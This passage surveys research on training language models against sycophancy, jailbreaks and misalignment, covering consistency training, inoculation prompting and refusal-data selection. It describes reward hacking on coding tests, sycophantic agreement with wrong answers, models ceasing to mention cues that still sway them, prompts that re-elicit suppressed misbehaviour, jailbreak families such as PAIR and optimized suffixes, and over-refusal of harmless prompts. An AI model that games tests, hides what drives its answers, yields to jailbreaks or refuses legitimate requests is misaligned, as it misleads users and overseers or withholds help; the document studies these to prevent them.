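Two of the best-known follow-ups tested sycophancy only on new questions with the same kind of cue, so they show that the training works on newer models but not whether it transfers to other cues. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that after BCT, Gemma 3 4B resisted wrong suggestions 74% of the time, up from 62%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 89% of the time, up from 86%. Han and colleagues' version, in which the model writes new responses throughout training, cut the BRR of three newer models by 76% to 85%, compared with 36% to 72% for BCT.

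Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained on copied arguments, one of the two cues that had barely improved in the original experiment, and tested on five others using very hard exam questions. BCT reduced the average effect of the held-out cues in Llama-3.1-8B but not in GPT OSS 20B, mainly because the planted answer became more effective in that model. The reductions were also smaller than in the original study. The researchers attribute this to the harder questions but did not test that explanation.

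Their own method, rate matching, did transfer to the held-out cues in both models. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Let p be the share of responses that pick the cued option when the cue is present, and p₀ the share that pick it when the cue is absent. Each response to the question with the cue earns

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p),

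where T is 1 if the response picks the cued option and 0 if not. If p = 0.40 and p₀ = 0.05, a response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that does not earns +0.14. As p approaches p₀, both rewards shrink to zero. The reward depends only on the final choice, so the model is free to reason in its own way. In principle the method could also handle answer order, because it can pull several versions of a question towards their average without needing a clean one. Imran and colleagues left answer order out of their tests.

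Gupta and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They trained models on the same prompts with four methods: BCT, rate matching, activation consistency training (which makes the model's activations on the cued question more like those on the clean one), and a similar method that matches attention (how much weight the model gives each earlier word). The table shows how much less often each trained Llama-3.1-8B model switched from a correct answer to the cued wrong one.

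| Method | Drop on the trained cue | Average drop on five held-out cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BCT | 20 points | 0 points |
| Attention matching | 28 points | 7 points |
| Activation consistency | 32 points | 10 points |
| Rate matching | 51 points | 23 points |

On Gemma, all four methods also worked less well on held-out cues than on the trained one. Self-training without any cue achieved two-thirds of BCT's reduction on Gemma's trained cue, but it made Llama follow cues more. Each method used its inventors' settings, which may partly explain the ranking. The models answered with a single letter, whereas BCT and rate matching were meant for models that reason before answering.

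Training on one cue can transfer to others, but not reliably. BCT failed to produce this transfer in GPT OSS 20B in one study and in Llama in a second, although Llama had shown it in the first study. Developers can't count on getting the 37% found in GPT-3.5 with a different model or training set.

### A shared mechanism, treated at the entrance

Some transfer is plausible because different cues seem to affect answers through some of the same attention heads (small components that carry information from one word to another). In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for the heads that make models give in to four kinds of cue: suggested answers, planted answers, distractor facts and wrong examples. They reset a few heads to the values those heads have when the question contains no cue, then checked whether the correct answer came back. In three models, resetting eight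 heads restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where a cue had changed it, compared with at most 8% for random heads. In both models they checked, heads chosen without using one kind of cue still restored most of the correct answers that this cue had changed.

Consistency training does not seem to weaken the heads that carry the cues' influence, although doing so should protect against several cues at once if they work through the same few heads. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, resetting the heads after training still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, about as many as before. For activation consistency and attention matching, most of the change was in earlier layers, which feed the heads. Training may mainly reduce how much of the trained cue reaches the shared heads, so cues that arrive by other routes can still affect them. That would explain why transfer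 is partial and why position matters so much, but the evidence is only suggestive.

### What the model learns to ignore

A user's suggestion is sometimes right, so a model that ignores every suggestion loses the benefit of the correct ones. This problem is similar to over-refusal, and a test that uses only wrong cues misses it. Gupta and colleagues found that correct cues lost at least as much influence as wrong ones under all four methods. Pooled over positions, the drop for correct cues was 1.1 to 1.4 times the drop for wrong ones, except for BCT on Llama, where the ratio was higher because wrong cues had barely lost any influence. Using the answer key to choose BCT's targets mostly weakened the training's effect on both kinds of cue and did not make the model better at telling them apart.

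Chua and colleagues found a related drawback. Their trained model followed ordinary instructions as well as before, but its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require going along with an apparent mistake, such as repeating a misquoted proverb exactly. The control scored 49.5% on these tasks.

BCT can also teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still sways it, because the saved responses used as training targets never refer to the cue. Imran and colleagues found that when a cue had changed the answer, models trained with BCT mentioned it substantially less often in their reasoning, for held-out cues as well as the trained one. This happened even where the reduction in bias did not transfer, as in GPT OSS 20B. Rate matching largely avoided the problem on held-out cues.

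All of these methods also assume that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that consistency training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

### From suggested answers to jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues also used BCT against jailbreaks, with the bare harmful request as the clean question. They wrapped these requests in role-play, added adversarial text before or after them, and hid them in long lists of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the bare request but answered the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. This is mined training from a fairly broad pool, so it differs from the single-cue experiment in its choice of training examples as well as its subject.

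On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark and from 47.2% to 8.4% on a set of human-written attacks. It also made the model refuse more harmless prompts that look harmful. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. The training set contained no such prompts, and the researchers expect that adding some would help. Activation consistency had milder effects, with 52.2% of attacks succeeding on the first benchmark and 95.2% of harmless prompts answered on the first test. The published rates combine kinds of attack that the model had trained on with kinds that it had not, so they don't show how much of the improvement is transfer to new attack families.

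The jailbreak test by Han and colleagues is narrower than its near-perfect scores suggest. They trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 different ones, but the jailbreaks in both sets came from the same technique, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. A model that does well has learned to refuse new requests rewritten in this way, but the test doesn't measure whether it resists kinds of attack left out of training. The attacker that they trained against each model can search for new wordings, but it also works by rewriting requests.

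In their third experiment, which held out more, they taught models to volunteer safety warnings, such as that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for toddlers, and tested them on areas of safety that the training had not covered. Training on the model's own fresh responses transferred better than training on saved ones in two of three models, and about equally well in the third. Both methods used the same prompts, so the difference came from how the model trained on them.

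## Picking the prompt that elicits a bad behaviour most strongly

Inoculation prompting pairs an instruction with a bad answer, unlike consistency training, which pairs a cue with a good one. Developers use inoculation when their training data contains an unwanted behaviour that they cannot easily filter out. In the training prompts, they instruct the model to show the behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows it less when the instruction is absent.

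Researchers can use many instructions to request the same behaviour, and they have tested whether the one that elicits it most strongly is the best to train with. Their aim, however, is to stop a bad behaviour from spreading rather than to make a good one spread.

### Asking for reward hacking

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tried the method on reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. The training data were short Python problems, each with one visible test, and every solution cheated by returning the answer the test expected. For example, if the task is to sum a list and the test checks that [1, 2, 3] gives 6, the cheating function returns 6 for any list.

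Fine-tuning on this data normally teaches a model to cheat. To inoculate the model, the researchers left the solutions unchanged and added a line to each prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They then gave the trained model new problems without that line. A solution counted as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

With two of the four instructions the researchers tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although it had trained on no honest solutions. The researchers think it learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating solutions. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one against writing in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

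Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation. When they removed it after training, the model answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already makes the model give Spanish words a high probability, so training does little to change how it behaves in general.

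The method is already in use. Anthropic applied it in training Claude Opus 4.6, according to Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

### Does the strongest prompt work best?

If the surprise explanation is right, instructions that elicit more of the behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction elicited the behaviour before training. They then trained the model with each instruction and measured how well it behaved when the instruction was removed.

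| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation between elicitation and protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher because they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Harassing people in replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer in maths | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Cheating on coding tests | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Cheating on coding tests | Qwen 2 7B base | None, because no instruction elicited cheating |

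Elicitation strength accounts for about a third of the variation in protection when the correlation is 0.57 (0.57² ≈ 0.32), and about four-fifths when it is 0.90. Because the candidates included neutral and unrelated instructions, some of each correlation comes from separating relevant prompts from irrelevant ones. The rule may therefore be worse at ranking prompts that all ask for the behaviour.

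On the Qwen base model, which had only been pretrained, the rule didn't help in choosing a prompt for cheating, but inoculation still worked. The researchers suggest that a model without instruction training doesn't follow the request to cheat. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same model did respond to requests for mean Reddit replies.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing what a prompt elicits. They trained a Qwen model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with "You are Alice" in the system prompt, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. A model that skipped the first stage but had the same fine-tuning answered in German as Bob too. The Alice prompt seems to have worked only because the model had learned to associate it with German. In a similar experiment with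 capital letters, however, the Alice prompt was much less effective than a plain instruction to capitalize.

### A simple model of the effect

Wichers and colleagues sketch a mathematical account. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C. C₀ is the ordinary context, and Cₛ is the same context with instruction s added. M₀ is the model before training, Mₛ is the model after training with s, and T* is the level of the trait in the training data. The account makes two assumptions:

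1. Training succeeds in its own context, so T(Mₛ, Cₛ) = T*.
2. A fraction k of the change in that context carries over to the ordinary one.

Together they give

T(Mₛ, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the training data always cheats, the model cheats 5% of the time without being asked before training, and k is 0.9. A weak instruction that elicits cheating 20% of the time leaves 80 percentage points to learn, so the trained model cheats 5 + 0.9 × 80 = 77% of the time without the instruction. A strong instruction that elicits cheating 90% of the time leaves only 10 points to learn, so the trained model cheats 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14% of the time without it.

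The equation also applies to wanted traits, so an instruction that elicits a useful trait will stop the model from learning that trait. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, with an instruction to be brief, it learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. When the responses were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful blocked the playfulness but also much of the empathy, because playful responses tend to be empathetic. The best instruction therefore elicits the unwanted trait strongly and the wanted one hardly at all.

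In these experiments, k was close to 1 across 32 combinations of trait, training data and instruction, though somewhat lower for large effects. But this was a toy setting with simple stylistic traits, and the researchers don't expect the account to predict every case.

### Strong prompts that failed

In the maths experiment, every instruction that elicited no extra sycophancy failed, but three that elicited a lot of it also gave little protection. The rule was therefore better there at eliminating poor candidates than at picking the best one. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. With Mixtral, by contrast, showing the model an example of a cheating solution elicited no cheating beforehand but protected well afterwards.

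Some prompts fail because they elicit a related behaviour instead of the intended one. When Wichers and colleagues told the model to praise the user during training, the trained model gave less praise but still agreed with wrong answers. Tan and colleagues found a similar split in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code. "You are malicious" also worked, but "You are evil" had much less effect.

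Another of their results is hard to explain by elicitation. A model can pick up a liking for owls by training on lists of numbers generated by a model that likes owls. The instruction "You hate owls" prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the word "owl" itself makes the difference.

Developers also need to know what the bad behaviour will look like before they can write a specific prompt for it. Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, points out that their fine-tuning experiments needed quite specific prompts, while Anthropic found that general ones work well in reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. General prompts can work in fine-tuning too when the target behaviour is general. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compares three strengths of prompt on three 6.9-billion-parameter models and reports that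 strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

Even a well-chosen prompt only suppresses a behaviour, which is not enough for sycophancy, where the model must also give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user on a rebuilt version of the maths test.

### A "ruthless" prompt before good responses

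In all of these experiments, the training responses contained the unwanted behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also tested a bad instruction paired with good responses. The training scenarios tempted the model to do something unethical in pursuit of a goal, and it declined in every response. The researchers added a system prompt that began "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals". On its own, this "ruthless" prompt makes misbehaviour more common, but training with it lowered the misalignment rate further. The paper reports this result only briefly, in an appendix.

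The equation predicts this result. Good responses put T* near zero, so the more misbehaviour the prompt elicits before training, the further training has to reduce it, and a fraction k of that larger drop carries over. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a researcher on the Wichers project similarly explained that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not reinforce the bad persona. Another participant had objected that this implied something implausible, that developers could get a well-behaved model by putting a malicious prompt before every response, good or bad. The ruthless result makes the idea more plausible, at least for good responses.

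It is also the closest of these experiments to strongest-trigger training, since it pairs a strong trigger with the response the developer wants. Ordinary inoculation instead pairs the strong prompt with a bad behaviour, and it succeeds if what the model learns under that prompt does not carry over to other prompts. A developer who teaches refusal on the strongest jailbreak needs the refusal to carry over to other jailbreaks, and the correlations between elicitation and protection are not evidence that it will. How far it carries over depends on k, which Wichers and colleagues measured between a prompt with an instruction and the same prompt without one, not between two kinds of attack. The experiment on biasing cues with GPT-3.5 suggests that k can be small, since training on a single wording of a cue had little effect on how the model responded to other cues.

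The ruthless result is also inconclusive. The prompt was fixed, but it came before thousands of different scenarios that resembled the ones in the test.

### Getting the behaviour back

Because inoculation ties a behaviour to a prompt, a similar prompt can bring it back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

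Innocent prompts can have the same effect. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" brought out misalignment in a model inoculated with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite. Training on the model's own responses, or on responses that include reasoning, made this less common but did not prevent it.

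Mixing bad data with ordinary data can also leave a trigger for the bad behaviour. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a system prompt asking for answers formatted as a Python string, as in the code data, raised the rate to 22.3% when insecure code made up a fifth of the mixture.

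Kwon and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would be triggers. They gave each inoculated model 18 system prompts and recorded its hidden state (its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it answered). They then compared each state with the average hidden state on the inoculated training examples. The closer the two were, the more misalignment the prompt tended to bring back, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Similarity in the meaning of the text was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

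The difference was larger when the suppressed behaviour was writing in capitals. Correlations were about 0.9 for hidden states and slightly negative for text similarity, probably because a prompt such as "Do not write in uppercase" is close in topic to the inoculation prompt but is the opposite instruction. A developer could use hidden states to decide which prompts to test first, but the evidence is only correlational and comes from one family of models.

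Inoculation can also make a model more likely to follow instructions to produce the unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. One of the two also became more likely to answer harmful requests in general.

Wanted behaviour can become tied to the prompt as well. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary prompt, if kept the same throughout training, can stop learned behaviour from appearing when the prompt is absent. Some of the apparent success of inoculation may therefore come from changing the prompt between training and testing, rather than from the prompt's content. Varying the prompt's wording across training examples widens the transfer, as it does with biasing cues. This can restore the wanted trait, but it also brings back more of the unwanted one.

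### Narrowing the trigger

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) used a single strong prompt for the bad examples and many different prompts for the good ones. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training positions. The prompts for the clean examples included neutral ones, unrelated ones and negations of the inoculation prompt. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt.

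Across six combinations of model and trait, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not ask for it, and on average preserved more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts gave only part of the benefit. Even without repetition, giving the clean examples diverse prompts led to less unwanted behaviour on average than giving them all the same helpful-assistant prompt.

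Putting bad examples in the clean set substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while training on clean examples with the inoculation prompt did little harm. If a developer is unsure whether an example is clean, it is therefore safer to train on it with the inoculation prompt.

The inoculation prompt still triggers the bad behaviour after this training. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad training responses under that prompt with clean ones, the behaviour it elicited fell roughly in proportion. They also trained models to misbehave only when the prompt included a password, which a developer could strip from users' messages.

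In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. They first train the adapter to produce the unwanted behaviour, then freeze it and train a second adapter on the mixed data while the first is attached. They discard the first adapter before release, so users cannot access what elicited the behaviour during training.

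An adapter can also elicit behaviours that no prompt can. Riché and colleagues tested three: writing in a cipher the model did not know, producing hate speech that a safety-trained model refuses to write, and sycophancy in a base model. Adapters suppressed all three better than inoculation prompts did. This fits the elicitation rule, because the method that elicited the behaviours more strongly also suppressed them better.

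They also looked for accidental triggers, using prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". Ordinary inoculation prompting left many triggers, while the basic adapter left none that they could find in three set-ups. But the basic adapter preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, and versions of the adapter that preserved more also left more triggers. The averages over all nine set-ups have wide margins of error, so the size of any overall advantage is uncertain.

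Africa and Holmes use an inoculation prompt that users cannot type. They add a new token (a unit of text in the model's vocabulary) and train it to stand for the unwanted behaviour while keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then use the token as the whole inoculation prompt and remove it before release. In their main tests, models trained with stratified inoculation gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when given the English inoculation prompt, compared with at most 8% for models trained with the token. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

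Some models still had the behaviour. Africa and Holmes gave an attacker the model's weights and used an optimization algorithm to write the system prompt. The attack brought back nearly as much bad advice from Gemma as it did after stratified inoculation, and about half as much from OLMo, but it failed on Qwen. They also compared the token with GRAFT, which sends what the model learns from flagged examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. GRAFT let less of the unwanted behaviour through, but on Qwen and Gemma it also preserved less of the wanted behaviour.

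## Refusal training on few prompts, one attack family or many harm categories

Unlike inoculation, refusal training has to carry over to wordings that are not in the training data. A few hundred examples are enough to teach a model to refuse most plain requests, and one method gets good results against jailbreaks with only 15 harmful prompts. How varied the prompts have to be is less clear, and seems to depend on the responses, the training method and how much safety training the model has already had.

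### A few hundred safety examples

Many open chat models of 2023 were trained to follow instructions without any safety examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many such examples would help. They drew 2,000 questions at random from a set that Anthropic had collected by hiring people to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question as an instruction and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal. The researchers then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three small models on the result.

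Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Its responses became less harmful with only 100 safety examples, and much less harmful with 500 to 1,000 (2% to 5% of the training mixture). Scores on general benchmarks did not fall. But with 2,000 examples, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". The researchers suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

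The form of the examples also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same questions rewritten as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. Training on an equal mix of both forms worked about as well as training on instructions alone.

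Even the model with no safety training disagreed with hateful claims when asked for its opinion, but it wrote arguments for the same claims when told to.

These tests used direct requests, and the researchers expected experts to find jailbreaks that still worked. Their caution was justified, because many unfamiliar attacks succeeded against the Llama model that Wang, Qin and colleagues trained to refuse plain requests.

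### Adding jailbreaks and their harmless twins

An obvious remedy is to train on jailbreaks as well. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, then had language models combine the tactics into new prompts. Their dataset, WildJailbreak, has four groups:

- plain harmful requests
- plain harmless requests that resemble them
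- harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks
- harmless requests in similar disguises

The last group is included because a model trained only on harmful role-play could learn to refuse all role-play. In the training experiments, all of these components helped produce a model that refused harmful requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

This is large-scale coverage training, and later researchers have used the dataset for both training and testing. But a developer who trains on many tactics still does not know which were necessary. To find out, someone has to train on one attack family and test on the rest.

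### One attack family against three

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) used five chat models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each training set had 15 harmful prompts and 15 harmless ones. The harmful prompts in a given set were either all plain requests, all human-written jailbreaks, all requests with optimized suffixes (strings added at the end), or five of each.

The test covered nine kinds of attack, with 235 prompts for each. Three were the training families, five were other kinds of optimized string, and the last was PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers. The researchers also tested the models on 500 ordinary requests and 250 benign look-alikes. The table gives averages over the five models.

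| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected, all nine kinds | PAIR attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Look-alikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untreated model) | 71.2% | 48.9% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 96.4% | 93.8% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 98.5% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| 15 optimized suffixes | 97.2% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
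| Five of each | 96.6% | 92.3% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Mixing the three families had no clear advantage. Training on plain requests alone did about as well, and training on human-written jailbreaks alone did slightly better. The model trained on the mixture rejected 88.7% of human-written jailbreaks, compared with 94.4% for the model trained on plain requests, although the mixture included five such jailbreaks. With so few examples, the particular prompts in the set may matter more than the number of families.

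The result for human-written jailbreaks gives some support to strongest-trigger training. These jailbreaks succeeded 43% of the time on the untreated models, compared with 30% for optimized suffixes and 10% for plain requests. But they probably also vary more in style than the other two families, so their strength may not be why training on them helped. The advantage was also small, and models trained on them answered slightly fewer ordinary requests.

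### Why this method may favour transfer

AttentionSwitch is an unusual way to train a model. It leaves the weights alone and learns to turn some of the attention heads up or down while the model reads the prompt. By default it selects 20% of the heads. It multiplies the output of each selected head by

α = exp[ ln 5 · tanh(q · w/√d + b) ],

where q is the head's normalised query vector (the numbers it uses to look for relevant earlier words), d is the length of that vector, and w and b are learned. The multiplier always lies between 1/5 and 5, and it changes with the prompt. Training chooses the heads and learns the multipliers together.

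The method learns only about 10,000 numbers, in models with billions of weights, and cannot change the direction of a head's output, so it mostly has to reuse computations the model already performs. The training responses are also refusals of the kind the untreated model already gives. If different jailbreaks suppress refusal through some of the same heads, adjusting those heads for one family should help against the others. This plausibly explains the transfer, but the experiment does not test it directly.

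By contrast, a model trained on the same 30 mixed examples with ordinary fine-tuning rejected 96.1% of attacks but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests. Most of its apparent transfer therefore came from refusing most requests, whether or not they were attacks. Obidov and colleagues did not repeat the single-family comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, so their result is not evidence that developers who use it can train on just one attack family.

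The held-out attacks are also fairly similar to one another. Five of the six attacks missing from the mixed training set use optimized strings, so they resemble one of the training families. Some were weak even against the untreated models, which already rejected 82% of attacks made with PEZ, one of the five.

PAIR is a better test of transfer, and it becomes harder when the attacker can respond to the defence. When the researchers reran PAIR against models already trained on the 15 plain requests, the rejection rate was 81.5%, compared with 93.8% on the fixed PAIR prompts. The defence still helped every model, but it was weaker than the results on the fixed prompts suggested.

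### Spreading examples over harm categories

A developer can also vary the subject of the requests, such as fraud, violence and self-harm, instead of the style of attack. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues tested this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). They chose examples from the safety data that Bianchi and colleagues had released, added them to 20,000 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the combined set.

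They used a language model to label each example with its harm categories and a classifier to label the behaviour it showed. Although the dataset was meant for safety training, some of its responses answered or refused harmless requests, or were safe but cooperative replies to harmful ones. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests improved safety most.

The researchers then compared three ways of choosing safety examples: at random, in equal numbers from each category, and in equal numbers from each category using only refusals of harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates on SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

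| Examples added | Random | Spread over categories | Spread over categories, refusals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Spreading the examples over categories on its own gave a small gain, one or two points for most set sizes, which is within the margins of error. Restricting the set to refusals usually added more. This suggests that the response type mattered at least as much as the range of subjects, although removing the other types of example also changed which prompts were in the set.

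Adding examples had a much larger effect than choosing them well. Attacks succeeded less often with 150 random examples than with 100 carefully chosen ones. Deliberate balancing may have added so little because random picks from a pool that covers many subjects will usually cover several of them. Balancing could matter more if one kind of harm dominated the pool.

The paper's headline figure is a reduction in harmfulness of up to 41%. This matches a fall from 2.37 to 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 4, when the researchers added 100 examples chosen by a related method that compares the meaning of texts. But the comparison is with no safety data at all. Random picks of the same number reduced the score to 1.84, so better selection accounts for less than half of the improvement. The same method also scored slightly worse with 150 examples, at 1.44, so the result for 100 may have been partly luck.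 (The abstract describes the added data as 0.05% of the training set, but 100 examples out of 20,000 is 0.5%.)

Spreading refusals over harm categories also had an advantage in four other models, with both 50 and 100 examples, though it was sometimes tiny. As the sets grew, Pham and colleagues saw over-refusal rise while the gains in safety levelled off. A well-chosen small set may therefore be useful even when more data is available.

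### A thousand examples from eighteen sources

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, built a set of 1,000 examples and aimed explicitly for variety. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests in eight categories from 18 sources, then cut these to about 41,000 by removing near-duplicates. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, was given a safety policy for each request's category and wrote a response. GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, relevance to the policy and soundness of reasoning, and 2,368 got full marks.

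The last step balanced the set. If a share p_c of the remaining examples belongs to a request's category and a share p_s comes from its source, its discard score is

D = p_c · p_s,

provided that both shares are at least average. Otherwise D is zero. The researchers repeatedly removed the example with the highest score until 1,000 were left. An example from a category with 30% of the data and a source with 20% would score 0.06, so it would go before one with shares of 20% and 10%, which would score 0.02. The final set is more balanced than the original but still uneven, because, as the extended version of *STAR-1* (2025) explains, some categories had few high-quality responses.

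Training on this set raised the average rate of safe responses in five reasoning models from 54% to 94%. On jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, the rate rose from 55% to 90%. Scores on maths, science and coding fell by about one point on average.

A comparison with SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset with 40,000 examples, suggests that size is not the main reason. Two of the models gave safe responses an average of 67% of the time after training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, 71% after training on all 40,000, and 92% after training on the 1,000 examples in STAR-1. They averaged 80% after training on a different 1,000 examples from STAR-1's source pool, whose responses had received lower scores.

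None of these comparisons isolates the effect of variety. STAR-1 differs from SafeChain in both its prompts and its responses, and the lower-scoring subset also contains different prompts. The researchers' ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method) test the quality filter and the reasoning. A fair test of variety would compare the balanced 1,000 examples with 1,000 from one or two categories, all with responses of the same quality.

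Variety among the harmful prompts in the set did not prevent over-refusal. Models trained on the set refused too many questions from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Wang, Tu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write harmless versions of the training requests and added as many as 915 of them to the set. Across two models, the score for avoiding over-refusal rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the rate of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

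### Measuring refusal by distance

Categories and attack families are crude measures of variety. Two role-play prompts can have little in common, while the model may process a role-play prompt and a fake system message in much the same way. Paul Wang (2026), in *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, presents a design that replaces these labels with a continuous measure, the distance between a test prompt and the training examples, to test how refusal changes as that distance grows.

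Wang uses the more than 80,000 harmful jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. He represents each prompt by the model's own embedding, a list of numbers that describes the text, and reduces its dimensions before measuring distances. He picks 47 prompts with many close neighbours for fine-tuning and 2,999 others at various distances for testing. He does this for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and uses a larger model to judge their answers.

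A curve of refusal against distance from the training prompts would be more useful than a single average. If refusal stays high at every distance, a handful of prompts is enough. If it drops sharply beyond some distance r, the training set needs an example within r of every kind of prompt that users are likely to send. Developers could then look for gaps in the set before training, instead of guessing which categories to add.

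Reading such a curve takes some care. Distant prompts may be easier or harder for the untreated model to refuse, so the useful quantity at distance x is the gain,

G(x) = P(refuses after training | x) − P(refuses before training | x).

A separate curve for harmless prompts is needed to show over-refusal. Training can also change the embeddings, so two prompts that start far apart may end up close together.

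### Better responses instead of more prompts

That last possibility is central to a rival explanation, in which the range of prompts is not the main problem. Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that the model already has the knowledge to recognise most jailbreaks, but training on short refusals teaches it a shortcut. It learns to connect the surface features of an undisguised illegal request with "I'm sorry", without reasoning about why the request is harmful.

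They express the argument with a bound from research on how models adapt to new kinds of data:

error on new attacks ≤ error on training prompts + d + λ,

where d is the distance between the two groups of prompts in the model's internal representation and λ is an error that training cannot remove. More plain requests mainly reduce the first term, which is already small. A better way of representing the prompts would reduce d. In a two-dimensional plot of activations from the refusal-trained model, unfamiliar attacks overlapped with harmless requests. After the researchers' own training they were mostly separate, though a plot of this kind is only suggestive.

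Their method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, changes the responses and keeps the same harmful prompts:

1. Add guidelines to each harmful request, telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect on its reasoning and give it a safety score between 0 and 1.
2. Require it to check the score before answering, and to refuse if the score is low.
3. Keep only responses that follow the guidelines and end in a refusal.
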